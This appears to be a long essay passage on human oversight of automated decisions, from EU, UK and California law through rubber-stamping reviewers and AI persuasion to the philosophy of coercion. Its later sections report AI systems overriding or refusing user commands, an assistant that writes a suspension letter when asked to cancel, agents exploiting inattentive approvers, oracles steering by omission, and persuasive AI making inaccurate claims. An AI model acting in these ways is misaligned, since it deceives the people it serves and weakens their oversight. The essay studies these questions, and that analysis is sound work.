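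The refusal rate is also a weak test of those habits. Suppose two banks each refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, a loan officer reads every file and agrees with the score in 96 cases. At the second, officers copy the score and make exceptions for four customers they know. An investigator could tell the banks apart by taking old files, replacing the low scores with high ones and asking the officers to decide again. If the first bank still refuses 80 of the applicants and the second refuses two, officers at the first bank are deciding mostly from the files, while those at the second are following the score.

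The CJEU had no such experiment to go on, and courts rarely will. But its approach is better than looking for a signature, because an employer or a bank can easily produce one, while changing what actually settles the outcome takes time and staff.

### Four newer rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. The UK restricts such decisions less than the EU does, because British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what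 counts as meaningful involvement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. It covers high-risk systems, including software for dismissing workers or assessing people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. A "reject" button can help a provider comply even if nobody presses it, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on what lenders actually do. The Article 14 duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

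The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and it protects self-employed riders as well as employees. An app that automatically closes a rider's account when her acceptance rate drops below 70 per cent would break this rule.

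California's law on automated discipline and dismissal, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

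The act doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that the courts will have to. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This seems sensible, since a dismissed picker can't know how long her manager spent on her dismissal letter.

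"Corroborate" may be a weak requirement, because the final act lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". In another version the Legislature described, that duty applied whenever an employer used the output to assist in a decision, not just when the employer primarily relied on it. The scan log for the picker who waited six minutes for help with a heavy box would confirm that she scanned nothing in that time. A reviewer who checked only the log could corroborate her dismissal without learning about the box.

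A conscientious reviewer would check the software's output against other records. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as a chronic absentee when his personnel file shows that he was on protected leave. In that case, the employer can't use the flag against him.

Legislators also narrowed the bill by replacing "worker" with "employee" and dropping references to closing workers' accounts, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. A self-employed delivery rider therefore has less protection than she would under the European directive. Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in October 2025 because he considered its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

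The table applies each rule to a manager who signs forty dismissal letters without reading them.

| Rule | What matters | Likely result for the unread letters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment | Whether the software's output in practice determines the dismissal | Automated decisions, unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK act | Whether the manager's involvement was meaningful | Automated decisions, lawful with safeguards unless they use sensitive data |
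| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design lets an overseer understand and override the software | The provider may have complied, whatever the manager did |
| Platform Work Directive | Whether a human being took the decision | No effect on a warehouse; for a delivery app, courts would have to settle whether an unread signature is enough |
| California act | Whether the employer relied solely or primarily on the software | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the output |

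### Adding a person as a remedy

All five rules assume that a person who takes a real part in a decision makes it better or fairer. But the strengths of people and machines don't simply add up, because working together changes how each performs. A person who would judge a single case well may judge badly when a machine sends her one every ten seconds. Policymakers often expect a system that includes both to have human judgement and machine speed. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after 1950s lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

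Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the human overseer is there to do. That person might correct errors, give the people affected the dignity of a human hearing, take responsibility, or just slow the process down. The manager with forty letters may be useless at correcting errors but still slow the process down, because a company that needs her signature can't dismiss forty people in a second. If a law requires "human oversight" without naming the task, nobody can check whether the overseer is doing it.

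A bigger difficulty is the weak evidence that overseers correct algorithms' mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame onto junior staff.

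Human oversight can do some good even when it is unreliable. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the machine gave a wrong one, but they had answered before seeing its advice, which few officials have time to do. Overruling a machine also doesn't necessarily correct an error. Kentucky's judges often overruled the bail recommendation, but in a pattern that disadvantaged Black defendants. Overseers like these may be worth having, but they are a poor reason to adopt an algorithm that would be too dangerous without them.

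Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. That would stop some bad systems when stopping them is easiest. But unforeseen cases will arise even with a good system, so someone still has to be able to refuse its output when they do.

When that person fails, she may get blamed for more than she controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The safety driver in the Uber crash had a fraction of a second to react, but Wagner cites driving research in which people took about 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate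 control.

People in that position may feel less responsible as well. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A company that includes a human for accountability could therefore end up with someone who takes the legal blame but doesn't feel responsible for the result.

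### An official who approves everything

Human involvement can fail to be "meaningful" for several reasons, which the word doesn't distinguish. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give more precise criteria in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

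Suppose software in a benefits office flags 120 claims a day as probable fraud. An official sees each claimant's name and a risk score, and presses "stop payments" or "reject". In an eight-hour day she has four minutes per claim, and she presses "stop payments" every time.

**Causal power** means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The official has it, because pressing "reject" keeps a claimant's payments going. She would lose it if the software flagged the same claim every morning until somebody approved the flag. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options". Article 14 of the AI Act requires the ability to override an output. That ability mainly secures causal power, which is the condition that rubber-stampers are most likely to meet already.

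**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. The official lacks it because she can't tell from a name and a score which claims are honest. Putting the full file on her screen might not help. If each file takes 20 minutes to read, 120 files take 40 hours, and she has only eight, so she would need fewer cases or more colleagues.

**Self-control** means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to keep paying attention, which can fade in an uneventful job. If 117 of the 120 flags are right, the official may stop checking them by mid-morning, even with time to spare. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing such jobs and recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy.

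**Fitting intentions** means wanting to do what the role is for. The official may have joined the office to help people get what the law entitles them to, but if her bonus depends on clearing the day's list, that may now be her main aim. She could then approve everything even if she has the button, the file, the time and a clear head.

The four conditions help an inspector because each failure has a different remedy. A working button won't help an official who lacks the files, nor will training if her bonus rewards speed. The conditions also avoid the weakness in Wagner's test of regular disagreement. An official who met all four and approved 120 correct flags would be an effective overseer, even though her log would look the same as the rubber-stamper's.

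Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This makes Elish's complaint more precise. The benefits official lacks epistemic access, so it would be unfair to blame her for wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payments. But she knows that she hasn't read the files, and if she signs a statement that she reviewed the claim, she is responsible for that false statement even if she isn't responsible for the error.

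Making oversight more effective can also reduce the overseer's choice. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise a person chooses, and on certain tasks people and machine together are more accurate when the person must choose from the set. If the machine narrows 16 possible answers to four, the person's empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2 while the results improve. A lawmaker who wants fewer errors would welcome this method, unless they also want a human to be able to reach any conclusion.

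The conditions are least clear about threats. Suppose the office dismisses the tenth of its officials who reject flags most often. An official can still press "reject", so on a literal reading her self-control is intact, but doing so now puts her job at risk. The Platform Work Directive directly addresses this by requiring that staff who oversee a platform's software have the authority to override it, and by barring the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for their oversight work. California's act bans retaliation against employees who assist its enforcement, which may or may not cover a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal. Without such protection, an employer could satisfy a rule that a person must decide by appointing a reviewer who could lose her job for disagreeing.

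## Advice and action by capable AI systems

Even a reviewer with a secure job, plenty of time and the whole file has to judge whether the software is right, and this gets harder as the software improves. If it knows much more about the case than she does, and can produce stronger arguments for its conclusion than she can against it, her right to reject that conclusion may give her little real choice. Writers on advanced AI debated this problem long before anyone could test it.

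### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals. Suppose a city wants less flooding. An oracle tells the council that a reservoir upstream would help. A genie told to "reduce flooding" starts buying land for the reservoir. A sovereign in charge of the city's welfare decides whether to spend money on flooding at all.

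Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An agent works out the best action and takes it, while a tool works it out and shows it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that developers might be able to build very capable AI as a tool, and that this would be much safer.

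Oracles and tools both give advice, so a bad plan does no harm until a person carries it out. This protection depends on people recognising bad plans. In an invented example, an adviser answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, while a person has a 70 per cent chance of being right on any question, including those the adviser gets wrong. If she rejects 100 of the adviser's answers at random and uses her own, the expected number of correct answers falls to 961. If she rejects only ten, and five of those are wrong, it rises to 992. She breaks even when three of every ten answers she rejects are wrong.

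Bostrom suggested asking an untrusted oracle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, two factors of a number may be hard to find, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the answer. A council can't check a fifty-year flood forecast this way. It could compare the answers of several oracles, as Bostrom also suggested, but that helps less if they all make the same mistake.

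An oracle can also influence people without making any mistakes. Suppose three sites for the reservoir are equally good and the oracle mentions only one. Everything it tells the council is true, and the council can reject the site, but the council doesn't know that the other two exist. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

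The right to ignore a better-informed adviser keeps much of its value when a decision depends on what the person wants, even if that person can't check any of the adviser's facts. The adviser may know how long a patient would live under each treatment without knowing whether she would give up a month of life to spend the rest at home.

Another reply to Karnofsky is that agents will outcompete tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act on their own will be more useful and more intelligent than those that wait for a person. Chai and Railton (2025) give reasons for both claims in *Agency in Humans and AI*. A driverless taxi has no time to consult anyone just before a crash, and systems also learn by acting. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed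 human input.

The argument about speed applies widely, but the one about learning applies best where a system's mistakes do little harm while it practises. AlphaZero could lose any number of games, but a hospital can't let a system learn by making mistakes that kill patients. Companies are still interested in agents. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or developing them, though "exploring" may involve little actual work.

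### Arguing with a faster opponent

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive than people: it could draft many replies and choose the most persuasive, it never got tired, and it had no reputation to protect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to test whether this had happened (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

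In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They didn't know which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except the randomly chosen online workers, whose bonus was £10.

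| Human persuaders | Number | Shift beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

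The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better or worse than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much it could say.

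People persuaded by facts can still act for their own reasons, so a large shift in opinion doesn't by itself show a loss of agency. It is more worrying that people could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Checking 37 claims at one minute each would take more than twice as long as the whole conversation.

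The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change people's actions as well as their opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who took part in the donation experiment were no more generous than the control group when offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

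These results come from paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers, with only a pound at stake. A friend or a trusted doctor might be harder to out-persuade. The fading of persuasion matters less for immediate decisions, such as signing a contract. Nobody yet knows what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive system every day.

### People who ask for instructions

In these experiments, researchers had told the AI to change people's minds. In ordinary use, people often ask an assistant to tell them what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that such conversations take judgement away from users. The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote it.

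The researchers count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a user who repeatedly asks for the exact words to send to a partner creates potential for "action distortion", even if the messages say what the user meant.

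Claude models screened and rated the conversations so researchers didn't have to read them. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

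Evidence of actual harm was rarer than evidence of potential harm. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as an imagined conspiracy, and acted on it. About one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had done something their values didn't support. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

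Both counts probably miss cases, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. But the classifier also makes mistakes, and the company used its own model to assess its own product. When people checked a sample, more than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of theirs. This supports the broad pattern, but offers less support for a rate as small as one in 1,300. Other assistants may have quite different rates.

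In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of regretting an action, but above average where they had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because they didn't know it was distorted. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect lost judgement would miss some of the worst cases. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

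Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant can be harmless, and a person who has one draft a complaint to the gas company may just be saving an hour. The concern is greater for the users who asked whether to shower or eat first. They could ignore every answer without penalty, but some had stopped trying to decide without asking.

### From operator to observer

An AI agent is software that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, and can change things along the way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles an agent's user can have and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

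| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents on request | Plans and runs the project |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks for guidance | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
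| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Grants or rejects the request |
| Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

These roles are defined by what the user does, unlike the Sheridan–Verplank levels. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the role independently of the agent's ability, so a very capable agent could still consult its user before every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that instead links higher autonomy to progress in capability. The two views are compatible because better technology makes more roles possible, but the developer still has to pick one.

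A user who approves every request from an AI agent has no more control than one who only observes it, although the approver's role appears to offer much more. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that could earn money by itself if its user gave a simple approval, which they say would be about as risky as one that needed no approval. They leave open how to stop users from rubber-stamping requests, and warn that an agent with aims of its own could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention.

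An experiment with 360 people suggests that people can easily approve an action that doesn't do what they want. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that prioritise what they have inferred about a user from earlier exchanges over the user's current request. In one version of the experiment, the assistant was asked to cancel and wrote a letter that asked only for a suspension. Seventy-five per cent of participants sent it. Eleven of those who sent it still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The others may have come to prefer suspension, or may have settled for the letter they were given.

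When the assistant openly resisted the request instead, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed their instructions. Open resistance obstructed people more but left them better informed about what they were doing. The experiment covers a single letter, so it can't show how often people in everyday work approve agents' actions without reading them.

The damage from a careless approval also depends on what the agent can do. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) grade this separately from supervision. Their scale runs from agents that only work on text the user supplies to agents that can make payments or submit final documents. An official can correct a draft record later, but may need a formal appeal to undo a submitted one. Safin and Balta therefore consider it workable to let an agent run almost unsupervised if it can only read outside sources,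 for example to scan new laws and post summaries for staff.

An agent that can't alter official records is close to Karnofsky's "tool AI", but it can still influence the people who do alter them. If its summary of a new law omits an exemption, officials may refuse hundreds of valid applications.

### What workers want from agents

Workers and developers may disagree about how much an agent should do. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks and asked 52 AI experts to assess the same tasks. They used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent does the task alone, at H2 it needs a little human input, and at H3 person and agent are equal partners. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

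Workers in 45.2 per cent of occupations most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents. For 46.1 per cent of tasks, workers were positive about having an agent do the whole task, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. Among the 28 per cent who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, the most common concern was its accuracy or reliability.

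The scale is a weaker guide to agency than its name suggests. Shao and colleagues report the answers as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker might think a task needs her and still hate doing it, or want to keep a task that a machine could do alone. The scale also doesn't measure whether workers have a say in what they do. Someone who spends all day typing in codes that an agent can't read is at H5, because the agent can't function without her, but she may have no choice about anything. The experts' assessments of what was feasible are also out of date, because the survey ended in May 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since then.

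### Losing influence without an order

People might keep the right to refuse every piece of advice and still lose control of what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole, through small steps and without any AI system seizing power. As AI outcompetes people in work and in producing culture, the economy and other large systems depend on people less, which makes it harder for people to keep those systems aligned with what they value.

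Capable AI systems could reduce people's agency without restricting what they can do. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the workers. If AI systems can do the same jobs, the workers can still walk out, but the factory keeps running and the employer feels less pressure to meet their demands. Similarly, a government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a reason to care about its workers, which would weaken if the money came from a few AI companies.

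Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could drift away from human values even while people are formally in charge. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) adds that groups of AI agents could direct more and more work towards sustaining the group, and argues for training agents to leave authority over social arrangements with their users.

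The most serious objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment is that a gradual loss gives people many chances to interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. Workers who are losing their bargaining power still have votes, and they have strong reasons to use them before the process is complete. Governments could tax AI companies, restrict some uses or slow development.

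But people may notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. A company that keeps its human staff while its competitors automate may go bankrupt, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could avoid the outcome, and they call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but the danger remains if coordination fails. Their argument is also a forecast about whole societies, so neither the persuasion experiments nor the Claude conversations can confirm it.

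### When the machine refuses

If people always had the last word, they could order machines to do harm. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes disobey, just as a guide dog refuses when its blind handler tells it to cross in front of a car. In her five steps, the machine keeps a standing goal, such as a person's safety, and works out the person's immediate goal and their plan for reaching it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the machine can ask a question, suggest another plan or override the command.

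Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, add that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to overrule it in some cases. Their proposal depends on the reason:

| Reason for the machine's refusal | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
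| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Something else is more important, or another machine will do it | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user would have to show authority to do so and accept liability for the result. Slavkovik and colleagues let people risk their own safety but not the safety of bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. That is a good principle, but the proposal applies it inconsistently. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. According to the table, the user could override this refusal because it rests on ethics or law. But the people who receive the emails haven't agreed to the risk either, and the sender accepting liability won't help them much if nobody can find the sender.

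The guide dog is also awkward for the proposal, because Slavkovik and colleagues group it with cases where the user should have no choice, but argue elsewhere that users should be able to override refusals that protect only themselves. One way to reconcile the two positions is to ask whether the user knows about the danger. A handler who can't see the car hasn't chosen to risk being hit by it, and there is no time to explain. A surgeon who understands why a robot objects to a risky technique can make an informed choice, but the patient bears the risk, so the surgeon's acceptance of liability shouldn't be enough to override the objection.

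Mirsky suggests that a self-driving car might break its own speed limit if a passenger has a medical crisis. In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a robot taxi on the way to hospital refuses to make an illegal U-turn until the passenger forces it to. Mirsky's car would help an unconscious passenger, but it could also speed unnecessarily if it mistook sleep for a stroke. In the taxi, the passenger makes that judgement and so keeps more agency, as long as they are awake and know how to overrule it.

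Requiring a machine to give reasons also gives it a chance to persuade. For refusals based on ethics or law, Slavkovik and colleagues want users to contest the decision in a structured dialogue, with rules about when it ends. A system that can out-argue champion debaters might win most of these dialogues, including those where it is wrong. People risking only their own safety should therefore be able to overrule the machine after hearing its reasons, without having to win the argument. Designers could also limit how much the machine says. The AI in the persuasion experiments lost its advantage at about 50 words per message, but the researchers had also slowed its replies, so short messages alone may not be enough.

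## Whether there is a sharp boundary

A passenger who overrides a robot taxi's refusal to make a U-turn still has a choice, but a driver whose limiter holds the car at 30 mph has lost the choice to go faster. Most machines that direct people fall somewhere between these cases. Philosophers have suggested that agency might stop when advice becomes an order, when refusing starts to carry a penalty, or when refusing becomes impossible. Agency may instead fade gradually, with no sharp boundary.

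### Orders that replace a person's own judgement

Suppose a friend tells a driver that the coast road is quieter. She considers this along with what she knows about the weather and the time, then decides which way to go. If a police officer at a roadblock tells her to take the coast road, he expects her to take it because he told her to, not to treat what he said as one more fact to consider.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (1982) that the distinguishing feature of a command, whatever it is about, is that the speaker wants the hearer to act on it instead of working out what would be best. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued that an order gives a person both a reason to do something and an "exclusionary reason", which Philopedia's *The Morality of Freedom* defines as a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

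According to Owens in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, somebody obeys a command only when they comply because of its source and not because of the action's other merits. If that is right, no amount of emphasis turns advice into an order. Very strong advice may outweigh everything else, but the person still weighs it against other considerations.

*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) describes an umpire who obeyed a machine in roughly this sense during the 2007 Wimbledon men's final. Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call on one of his shots, and the Hawk-Eye replay showed the ball touching the baseline. Roger Federer thought it had landed out. The umpire, Carlos Ramos, seemed to agree with Federer, but he accepted the replay. He was physically able to announce a different score, but he put the machine's judgement ahead of his own because the rules of tennis gave it priority.

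People don't always lose something they should want to keep when they obey. Raz thought authority was normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. A pilot who obeys a collision-avoidance command at once is pursuing her own aim, because airline crews want to avoid other aircraft and do so more reliably if everyone follows the commands than if each crew invents a manoeuvre.

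A penalty isn't enough to make an instruction a command in Hart's sense. His chapter *Laws, Commands, and Orders* points out that people don't naturally speak of "commands" where somebody has only threats to rely on, as a gunman does. The word suggests a stable hierarchy, such as an army. A courier who accepts a delivery to protect her acceptance rate may feel no duty to the app. She weighs the threat to her rating along with the stairs and the fee.

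A boundary drawn here depends on what the speaker means, but the effect on agency depends on how the hearer takes the message. Weggemans mentions a man who wanted to see the Pope, typed "Rom" instead of "Rome" into his navigation system and ended up in Germany, a thousand miles away. The system only advised him, but he seems to have stopped checking. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen made the opposite mistake when they treated a collision-avoidance command as one instruction among several.

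Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Weggemans also describes, show how far people can go in obeying an order that nobody enforces. Milgram's experimenter told participants to give a protesting man electric shocks, using switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone who stopped, yet many participants continued to the last switch. Milgram thought they had come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes.

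Hart and Raz could reply that the man who wanted to see the Pope never thought he had a duty to obey. He trusted the system about where Rome was, as people trust an atlas. That distinction is fair, but it means that advice can also replace a person's judgement. Advice and orders do differ in what somebody is asking of a person, but that difference is a poor guide to how much choice the person has left. An unenforced order removes no options, and advice can lead people to stop thinking.

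### A bonus and a fine

One warehouse might pay a picker 90 euros a day, plus a bonus of 10 if she refuses no instructions. Another might pay her 100 euros a day and fine her 10 if she refuses any. At both, she earns 100 euros on a day without refusals and 90 on any other day, but many people would call the fine a threat and the bonus an offer.

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gives a reason for treating them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a simplified version of his account. Applied to a warehouse, a company coerces a worker out of refusing if:

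- it aims to keep her from refusing;
- it tells her that it will do something that makes refusing less attractive than complying;
- she believes it;
- she complies, partly to avoid that consequence.

The bonus could meet all of these conditions, so Nozick also needs to separate threats from offers. He compares the consequence with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If refusing would leave the worker below the baseline, the company has threatened her. Telling her that she will earn 90 euros for the day if she refuses is therefore a threat if her normal pay is 100, but not if it is 90.

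But the baseline can change. Suppose every picker has earned the bonus every day for three years and taken on rent that depends on it. They now expect 100 euros, so losing the bonus has become a fine, although nobody changed the contract. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), explains a related objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

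"Normal" can also mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a delivery company has always illegally kept its riders' tips and now promises to pass them on to anyone who accepts every order. This is an offer compared with what riders are used to, but a threat to go on keeping their money compared with what the company owes them. Nozick discussed a much harsher case, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him a beating if he does a task. When the two baselines differ, Nozick would use the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

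Alan Wertheimer always uses a moral baseline. He considers a proposal coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating their rights, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman objects to moral baselines. He argues that coercion is wrong fundamentally because it undermines freedom, so it makes little sense to decide whether someone is being coerced by first asking whether they are being wronged.

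Zimmerman's objection to a moral baseline seems right for measuring how much choice a machine leaves. If an employer may fairly deduct 10 euros for refusing a safe and simple task, the deduction is not a threat under a moral baseline. The same deduction for refusing to lift a dangerous load is a threat. The second worker has a better complaint, but both workers have the same choice between doing the task and losing 10 euros.

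### Threats without anyone who threatens

Software raises a further difficulty for Nozick's account, because a penalty can arise without anyone intending it as one. *Coercion* (2026), another handout in the same course, explains that Nozick distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons. An employer who tells staff that the business will close if they vote for a union is making a threat if the employer would rather stay open and says so to deter them, but is giving a warning if the employer would close anyway and says so only to inform them.

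Suppose a delivery company trains its software to send each order to the rider most likely to accept it quickly. The software learns from past behaviour, so riders who decline orders get fewer offers. The company wants fast deliveries and has never thought about deterring refusals. A rider who declines a delivery up an unlit staircase could lose as much income as under a deliberate penalty, but nobody has threatened her. If the company notices the effect and keeps it because it makes riders more obedient, the same software becomes part of a threat.

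Someone can also be coerced without being unfree, or the reverse, as the handout on Nozick shows. A man who doesn't know that the police would catch and punish him for robbing a bank is, on Nozick's account, unfree to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. Someone who gives in to a bluff has been coerced, even though the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. Machines can put people in either position. A rider who has never heard of the 70 per cent threshold may lose her account without ever receiving a threat, and a picker may give in to an on-screen warning about reviews that nobody carries out.

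### Enough options, and acceptable ones

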